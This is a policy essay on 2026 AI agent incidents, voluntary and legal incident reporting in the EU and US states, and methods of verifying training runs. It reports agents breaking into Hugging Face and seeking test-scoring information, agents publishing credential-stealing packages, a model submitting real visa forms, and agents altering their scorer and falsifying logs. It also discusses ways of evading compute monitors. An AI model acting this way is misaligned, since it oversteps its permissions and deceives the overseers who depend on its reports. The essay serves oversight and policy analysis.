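### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about disclosure

In 2026 several AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, took serious actions that their developers had not intended. These cases are a rough test of voluntary disclosure, because the developers knew first and had to decide when to tell others.

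In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 700 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. By 4 August, OpenAI had confirmed the break-in, and Anthropic had confirmed that its own models had done the same three times.

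On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models. One was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It sent one in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In another case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

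Sources disagree about when Anthropic told the government about the visa applications. Aydogan cites a State Department official who gave the date as 8 October. TMTPost's *特朗普政府要求AI公司在发生安全事件后立即上报*, a short Chinese report based on state television, dates the disclosure to late September. Both could be right if Anthropic told another part of the government first.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | Philadelphia police tip |
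|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 2026 | May and August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Detection | No date in Forlini's report | By 8 October, or by late September if TMTPost is right | About two months later, with notice |
| Notice to those affected | No date in Forlini's report | 8 October | About two months after the event |
| Publication | By 4 August | 9 October | 9 October |

The disclosures count in favour of the voluntary approach. Anthropic told the State Department and published its report before the White House announced any duty to do so. OpenAI confirmed an embarrassing break-in within weeks.

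The delays count against it. The State Department heard about the May application 130 to 160 days later, and about the August ones after 38 to 68 days. A CAP company has 30 days to report a completed transaction. This comparison is a little unfair, because a company always knows that it has sold a subsidiary, while a developer may not know what its model did during a test. Detection is therefore probably the bottleneck. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed, better monitoring would have shortened the delay much more than greater willingness to disclose.

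Disclosed incidents also cannot show how many go undisclosed. The public learns of an incident only if the developer notices and reports it, or a victim discovers it. A developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Anthropic's longer list could mean that its models behave worse, or that it looks harder for problems. Only outside checks of developers' records, including those of tests where nobody reported a problem, could determine which.

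Government testing before release was also poorly suited to preventing these incidents. Officials test what a model can do, but the Hugging Face incident also happened because OpenAI's agents could reach the outside world and one another during the company's own test. A government tester could have found the agents highly capable without learning how well OpenAI had isolated them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so any check before its release would have come long before it sent the false tip.

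### From voluntary reports to a declared duty

The White House responded to Anthropic's report the same day. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Some developers have separate statutory reporting duties, which do carry penalties.

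A duty to report immediately takes effect only once a developer notices something to report. Without a minimum standard of monitoring, developers therefore have an incentive not to look. Tax authorities dealt with the same problem by checking companies' control frameworks.

A few days later the force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training, according to Hoefer. These measures come closer to covering training runs than anything in the testing agreements. But companies would report on a run only when something had gone wrong, so officials would learn nothing about an uneventful run that was producing a dangerous model.

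Developers may also conclude that openness works against them. Anthropic's disclosure led to new demands on the whole industry within hours. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A state should be free to sue a company that causes harm, whether or not the company reports it. But if a company that reports an incident gets the same treatment as one that hides it, the main reasons left to report are conscience, reputation and the risk that someone else will find out.

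### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies disclose through their employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

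The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

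The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer needs rules about what its staff send to outsiders, because a careless message could expose customers' data or help someone steal a model. But researchers could break such a rule in good faith by giving an evaluator information it needed. To settle it, an outside investigator would have to read the messages and compare them with the policy in force at the time.

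But the dismissals can affect disclosure even if OpenAI is entirely right about them. Employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, and officials who test models the company supplies voluntarily depend on the same employees. Parliament, too, relied on whistle-blowers to learn about the Goldman Sachs settlement. Evaluators embedded in a developer, as some proposals recommend, would depend less on staff taking such risks. If evaluators aren't embedded, they and the developer could at least agree in writing, before a training run begins, who may talk to whom and about what.

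## Legal duties to report on frontier models

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report on their models. Only the European law requires developers to notify a regulator about a large model before its training ends, and that notice need include little beyond the amount of computing. The other reports come later, when staff start using the model, when customers get it, or when something has gone wrong.

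### The European notice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could do large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

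The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The second trigger can require notice much earlier. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations that takes 90 days at a steady pace would pass the threshold on the eighth day, and a deadline counted from then would expire on about day 22. But the developer knows the size of the run once it commits the chips. If it does so two months before the start, the notice is due about six weeks before training begins.

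The Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also connects the deadline to the computing threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the reason, which is that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer could still call its budget provisional for as long as possible, and an outsider would struggle to prove when the plan became firm.

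Another provision seems to point the other way, because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Taken literally, this would exempt the whole training run. But then the reference to a threshold that a model *will* meet would have almost no use, because developers rarely release a model before it has used most of its computing. The European Commission's help desk for the Act states that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions a middle position: the duties apply throughout the development of any model intended for the EU, but the AI Office cannot enforce them until the launch. That seems the most sensible reading, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the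 question. On this reading, a developer that misses the deadline faces no penalty until it releases the model.

The duty also depends on the model being placed on the EU market. In its general guidance, the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This might include a model that writes code for a commercial product but exclude one that only helps the developer's own researchers, even if it is the company's most capable model.

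The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to describe the model's purpose, the planned safety tests or the security of the chips. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, learns from the notice that a large run exists and roughly how large it is. It has to get the rest by other means.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

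The other main instrument is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

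A signatory must finalize a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its first model above the threshold, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. In the framework, the company names trigger points, such as a certain amount of computing or a stage of development, at which it will run extra, lighter tests. It also estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. An official who reads the framework should know roughly when staff will test checkpoints and what results would worry them.

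However, the company can wait to send its results to the AI Office until it submits a Model Report. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version first. It covers the tests, any outside evaluators' findings, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory's framework covers the whole company, so its second and third models lead only to updates to it. For those runs, the AI Office may receive only the bare notice before release.

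All providers, whether they sign or not, must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and hand it over when the AI Office asks. They must also publish a summary of the training content.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the AI Office had no formal power to enforce them. It has had that power since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office may now:

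- demand information and documents
- get access to a model in order to test it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases
- fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The access can include source code, and the office may appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

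The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates and powers. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A developer's chatbot and the model behind it therefore now have the same supervisor. The office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the National Law Review.

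The office can also learn about models from sources other than their developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then designate the model even if the developer never submitted a notification. Hiding a large training run is therefore risky, since hundreds of people may know about it. These channels are less useful when a developer submits a notice that is accurate but uninformative.

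### A reporting duty with an awkward definition

Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement.

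OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but this duty may not have required it to, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. This is because the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems. The nearest category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

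OpenAI has said that the internal model mainly responsible was "not intended for public release", so on a narrow reading the Act didn't cover it. The institute thinks the duty to report applied because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and went on sale while the incident was under way. That argument is persuasive, but it wouldn't apply to an incident involving only unreleased models, and a developer would then have a reasonable legal case for not reporting it.

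In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report the incident, and the institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. One reported incident and one unreported one are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that, under the present definition, reporting still depends partly on the company's goodwill.

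### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The run in the earlier example would pass 10²⁶ operations on day 75 of 90. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

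Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. The state therefore learns a company's general procedures well in advance, but nothing about a particular training run until the model is released.

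The California Legislature's bill requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. No other duty described here gives a regulator regular information about models that the public may never see. But a developer can satisfy this duty with very little, because the law doesn't set out what the summary must contain and the office has no right to the assessment behind it. The word "any" also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that assesses less has less to report.

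Late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Confidentiality is reasonable for information about an unreleased model, and tax authorities promise it too. But legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of up to €300 million.

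A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Another category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is hard for anyone to judge.

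The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably didn't qualify. Even when an incident qualifies, the report only has to give the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The office can't order a technical investigation or a second report. California's Executive Order N-9-26 calls for amendments, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the break-in.

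The institute wants developers to report events that anyone can observe, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It would also require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures, a requirement that might have shortened Anthropic's delay over the Philadelphia tip.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The late changes removed contractors from this protection. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not obviously have protected the conversations at issue in OpenAI's dismissals, though other California laws might have.

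### Trust, but how much verification?

SB 53 grew out of a working group on frontier AI policy that the state's governor convened. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed the approach now known as "trust but verify". Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues followed it up in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

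The law does the first half of this better than the second. Before it took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) rightly objected that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) pointed to civil penalties that the Attorney General can enforce, but the Attorney General can do so only after someone has found a violation.

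The Carnegie report partly supports this view. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Its writers know the subject from inside, and one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. These ties don't discredit the analysis, but someone without them should also evaluate the law.

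There is little hard evidence to evaluate yet. The public gets only an annual, anonymised summary of incident reports, and the first is not due until 2027. The clearest result of the first year is that the year's best-known AI incident probably fell outside the reporting duty.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all of them centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a report when a training run starts. The other two laws have not yet taken effect, so practical experience comes only from California.

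New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought it closely into line with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also finds the scope of the two laws largely identical. The remaining differences make New York's law stricter in some ways and weaker in others. From January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. But the law lacks SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers.

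New York's legislature also originally passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois requires an annual independent audit under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the main step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor must be independent and experienced, and must be given all the material it needs while respecting the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

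An annual audit of a developer's compliance with its own framework is the closest American equivalent to testing a company's tax control framework. An auditor who can read internal records could find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised to run during training. But a developer that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The developer also hires the auditor. Because the audit happens only once a year, it will usually examine a training run after it has ended.

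Federal rules may also replace some state requirements. All three state laws let developers meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress has passed no such standards so far, and the White House's framework for testing models is voluntary.

### The federal rule of 2023

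The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that covered training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to require companies to report ongoing and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the training and the model weights against theft, and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that covered the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

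The 2023 order required developers to report much more about an unfinished model, including its security, than the European notice does. No American law now requires them to report any of this before or during training.

### What is due at each stage

The table covers the European duties and California's, the only state duties already in force. "Signatories" are developers that have signed the European code.

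| Stage of the run | What the developer must report | To whom | By when | Can the regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and computing budget | EU: that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | Two weeks after the developer knows | Doubtful before the model reaches the EU market |
| Main training | EU signatories: safety framework, if this is their first such model | AI Office | About five weeks after the notice | Partly, by comparing it with later reports |
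| Later training | Nothing specific | – | – | – |
| Internal use | California: summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No right to see the assessment itself |
| Release | EU: technical documentation | AI Office | On request | Yes, including by testing the model |
| Release | EU signatories: Model Report | AI Office | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes, including by testing the model |
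| Release | California: transparency report | The public | By release | No routine check |
| After an incident | EU: serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | Yes, but doubtful for unreleased models |
| After an incident | California: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent | It cannot order an investigation |

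The table lists the fewest reporting duties for the period in which a model acquires its abilities. A signatory may learn from a checkpoint in March that its model has become much better at hacking, but the AI Office may not find out until it reads the Model Report in August.

### The European code as a cooperative bargain

The code already works somewhat like a cooperative compliance scheme. Signatories disclose more, and earlier, than the Act expressly requires. In return, the European Commission offers them a recognised way to show compliance and promises to focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. They also enjoy "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must prove by other means that it meets them, which probably takes more work and leaves more room for dispute about whether it complies.

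For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. If the Commission fines a developer, the Act requires it to take commitments under the code into account.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the Commission. Meta refused in 2025, citing "legal uncertainties" and arguing that the code went far beyond the Act, as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. Much as in tax, a company that expects to disagree with its regulator has good reason to stay out, so a clean record among signatories would not by itself show that the code had made them safer.

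The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses formal powers only if these prove insufficient. This order of escalation follows responsive regulation, and since August 2026 the office has had credible sanctions to escalate to. The dialogues are meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, but the Commission's announcement doesn't include the number of dialogues or an example of a practice that changed. The Dutch and American tax authorities made the same mistake and later couldn't show what their schemes had achieved.

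The "increased trust" is also not yet justified, because the Commission grants it to signatories for being transparent before anyone has checked whether their disclosures are true. The office now has the power to check. If it regularly tested models and compared the results with the Model Reports, the Commission could base its trust on evidence.

Certainty is what large companies most want from a tax authority, and it is the benefit signatories get least. A developer can argue in its notice that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must accept or reject the argument. If it accepts, the extra duties end. This is an early ruling, but only on the model's classification. Later, if the AI Office is considering enforcement, a developer can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding and declare the matter closed. Between those two points,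 a developer that shows the AI Office a worrying checkpoint has no right to be told whether its planned safeguards will be enough.

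## Where the comparison between tax and frontier AI holds and fails

A company that discloses a doubtful tax position can get an early answer because officials have a law to apply, outside records to check and time to correct their mistakes. Regulators of frontier AI have less of all three. They also have far fewer companies to watch, which both helps and hurts them.

### A duty to fall back on

Cooperative compliance changes how and when a company meets a duty it already has. A company outside the scheme must still file a return and face a traditional audit.

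Frontier developers have no general duty comparable to a taxpayer's. Tax codes define taxable profit, but no law defines an acceptable level of risk for a model. If cooperation fails, the European AI Office can use enforcement powers similar to an audit once a model reaches the EU market. American federal officials have export controls, which can block a model but were not designed for examining one.

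David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability applies to every developer, including those that would never join a voluntary program. But it is a poor substitute for an audit, because a court looks at a model only after someone has suffered harm and sued, while a tax auditor can find an error that has no individual victim. Damages can also exceed everything a developer owns, whereas corporate income tax is a share of profit, so a company can normally pay it.

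Starting without a law may still be worthwhile. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recall that New York's banks supervised one another before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could insist on outside supervision before doing business with an AI developer.

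But as the paper concedes, a contract is least likely to hold when oversight is most needed, because a company that would lose money by stopping its work could withdraw or move the work abroad. Officials could learn a lot about ordinary training runs from a voluntary scheme. They could not rely on developers to report bad news, though, unless developers would lose something by leaving.

### What a regulator could promise

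An official who gives a company tax certainty applies a known law to known facts. The official may get the law wrong, but the answer does not usually depend on future discoveries.

Approving a planned training run would require the regulator to predict what the model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and that developers can fail to notice them. A regulator who approved a run based on its plan would be promising to accept a model that did not yet exist.

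The comparison works better for promises about procedure. A tax ruling also holds only if the company described the facts accurately, and it promises a particular tax treatment, not a good outcome. An AI regulator could commit in advance to the tests it will run, the time it will take, and the results that would make it ask for a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a review of this kind, with terms that an independent body would set in advance, much as medical researchers state before a trial what will count as success. Such a review can end on schedule even if the work of understanding a model continues indefinitely.

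Developers would have some use for predictability. Anthropic recently delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A company can budget for a delay of known length much more easily than for an open-ended one.

Still, a timely decision on a frontier model would be worth less than tax certainty. The review can miss a danger, and a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. The regulator would have to keep the right to reopen its decision when new evidence appeared, as it often would during later training. The regulator could more safely promise not to fine a developer for a risk that the developer disclosed in time, because it could still stop the model.

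### Mistakes that interest cannot repair

A company that pays €100 million in tax three years late, at 5% annual interest, owes about €116 million. Once it has paid, the state is roughly as well off as if the company had paid on time. A tax authority can therefore check the companies in its cooperative compliance programme lightly, let some errors through and collect the money later.

A payment can settle unpaid tax, but it can't undo the theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack on a hospital. Rosenbacke and colleagues list four reasons older forms of supervision fail for frontier AI: the speed of development, national borders, irreversible harm, and a system that may understand an inspection and plan around it. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedies they propose, but their list of problems doesn't depend on those remedies.

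OpenAI's experience in 2026 illustrates the problem of speed. Its engineers, who had full access to the company's systems, noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A tax official who understood a complicated transaction within two months would be doing well, but two months is two-thirds of a 90-day training run.

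On the other hand, many AI mistakes so far have been easy to correct, including the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted. Some tax losses are also permanent, such as when a company goes bankrupt before it pays. It makes more sense to identify which decisions are irreversible than to treat all AI development as irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and letting agents act outside a closed test environment may be too, depending on what they can reach.

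An AI regulator could copy the lighter checks of tax schemes for routine decisions, but not for decisions that could cause irreversible harm. Early disclosure also matters more in AI than in tax, because an AI regulator that learns of a problem late may have lost its only chance to prevent the harm, while a tax authority has only lost time.

### Checking a training run against outside records

Tax officials can often check a company's figures against someone else's, because one company's deduction is usually another's income, and banks, customers and financial auditors hold matching records. The nearest equivalents for a training run are records of computing, such as cloud bills, electricity data and the developer's own logs.

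*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Officials have to confirm that the developer did the work it declared, and that it did no other large-scale work in known or hidden data centres. Tax auditors similarly look for income that a company misreported and income that it left off its return.

**Bills and inspections.** Cloud companies already keep data on the main indicators a regulator would need, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But a cloud bill shows how much computing a customer bought, not what the customer did with it, and a developer that owns its data centres has no such bill. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates audits of cloud allocations as moderately effective and checks of export paperwork as weak. It gives on-site inspections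 a high rating, but these can also fail. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China in a scheme that used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels to deceive inspectors.

**Signs of training.** Training has a recognisable rhythm. In a large run, the chips compute, exchange results and update the model, about once a second. Several recent experiments tried to detect training from its effect on the chips:

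- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into nine types of AI chip, which report power, temperature and activity.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped their own probe around the power cable of one chip.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured one chip, but compared its current with earlier recordings of the work that the operator had declared.
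- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy overall, 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases | Needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on AI models the detector had not seen | Needs physical access to the chips |
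| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of undeclared training | Can fail unnoticed if the operator corrupted the earlier recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data, and other regular workloads also trigger it |

These results are impressive but hard to scale up. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour, so officials would need a way to combine the signals. The simulated meter produces a result every five minutes, so a 1% error rate means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to roughly one in a thousand day-long observations by combining the readings. They also found that, even with the most effective disguises, an operator needed about two to four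 times as much computing to train a small model equally well. If this holds for large models, it would be a strong deterrent at the frontier.

Most of this research is about detecting whether chips are being used for training. A developer in a disclosure scheme would admit that they are, so detection is most useful for finding runs that the developer did not disclose. Officials would also need to know how much computing each declared run used and whether it produced the model the developer showed them.

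Electricity use is a poor measure of the amount of computing, because operations differ in how much energy they take. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on one type of chip, which imply that power readings alone may fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure falls to 5.9% if officials can rerun the declared work under observed conditions and the operator faces other restrictions.

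Even 5.9% of a frontier cluster's capacity is a lot of computation. A cluster that performs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of its peak speed could perform 3 × 10²⁶ at full speed, and 5.9% of that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵, above the European reporting threshold. This is a rough upper limit from one type of chip, but it suggests that a power meter cannot replace access to the developer's records.

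A developer can log its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and a verifier can repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, alongside a register of all the work the developer's chips performed. But a dishonest developer can fake logs that pass an early version of this check for less than the cost of honest training, according to research that *SciCheck* (2026) reviews.

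*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is the best recent attempt to fix this. Its system records a compact mathematical fingerprint of the model at every update in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and replays randomly chosen steps. If it replays 1% of the steps and always recognises a false one, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 falsified steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a single falsified step.

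A tax auditor who samples invoices relies on the same arithmetic. The largest model that Liu and Sharma tested had about 2 billion parameters, and the system made its training take up to 19% longer. A trillion-parameter model would be 500 times larger. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge the output of a protected program running on its own machines.

Logs from one data centre do not record computing done in another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that a developer must later match its declared work to that traffic. The paper explicitly excludes undeclared computing elsewhere from its scope.

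None of these methods measures danger, whereas accounts record the profit that governments tax. But AI regulators have one advantage over tax officials, because they can test a checkpoint themselves as often as they like. A reliable log would show that the checkpoint came from the declared run. Together, the tests and the log could provide better evidence than many tax officials have.

The model must also be unable to alter the log. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Tax officials don't face this problem, because a ledger can't change its own entries.

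Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical methods until research makes much more progress. They consider whistle-blower programmes and staff interviews the closest to being ready for use. A regulator that started today would therefore depend heavily on what employees felt free to tell it.

### Six developers instead of thousands of taxpayers

HMRC supervises about 2,000 large business groups, while only six frontier developers have joined the White House's voluntary accord. A regulator could therefore supervise each developer closely with few staff. Ten full-time officials for each would total 60, about a third of the number of customer compliance managers at HMRC. They could follow every large training run rather than a sample. Staffing limited CAP, but here the main staffing problem would be finding people with the right skills.

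Comparisons are much harder to make in frontier AI than in tax. A tax authority can check whether a mining company pays less tax than other mining companies, and can estimate a scheme's effect by studying hundreds of members and non-members. Six developers with different models and security systems are too few and too varied for either method. Officials could compare successive runs at the same company, but methods change so quickly that it would be hard to separate the scheme's effect from ordinary technical progress. Public reporting would also be harder, because readers could often guess which of the six developers a result described. The ATO can publish the share of its 82 largest groups that have a high rating without revealing any one group's rating.

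The other difficulty is that frontier developers are hard to replace. A company that leaves a cooperative compliance scheme still runs its business and pays tax. A regulator that stopped a frontier developer's work might remove one of the industry's six leading companies, perhaps one that supplies the government.

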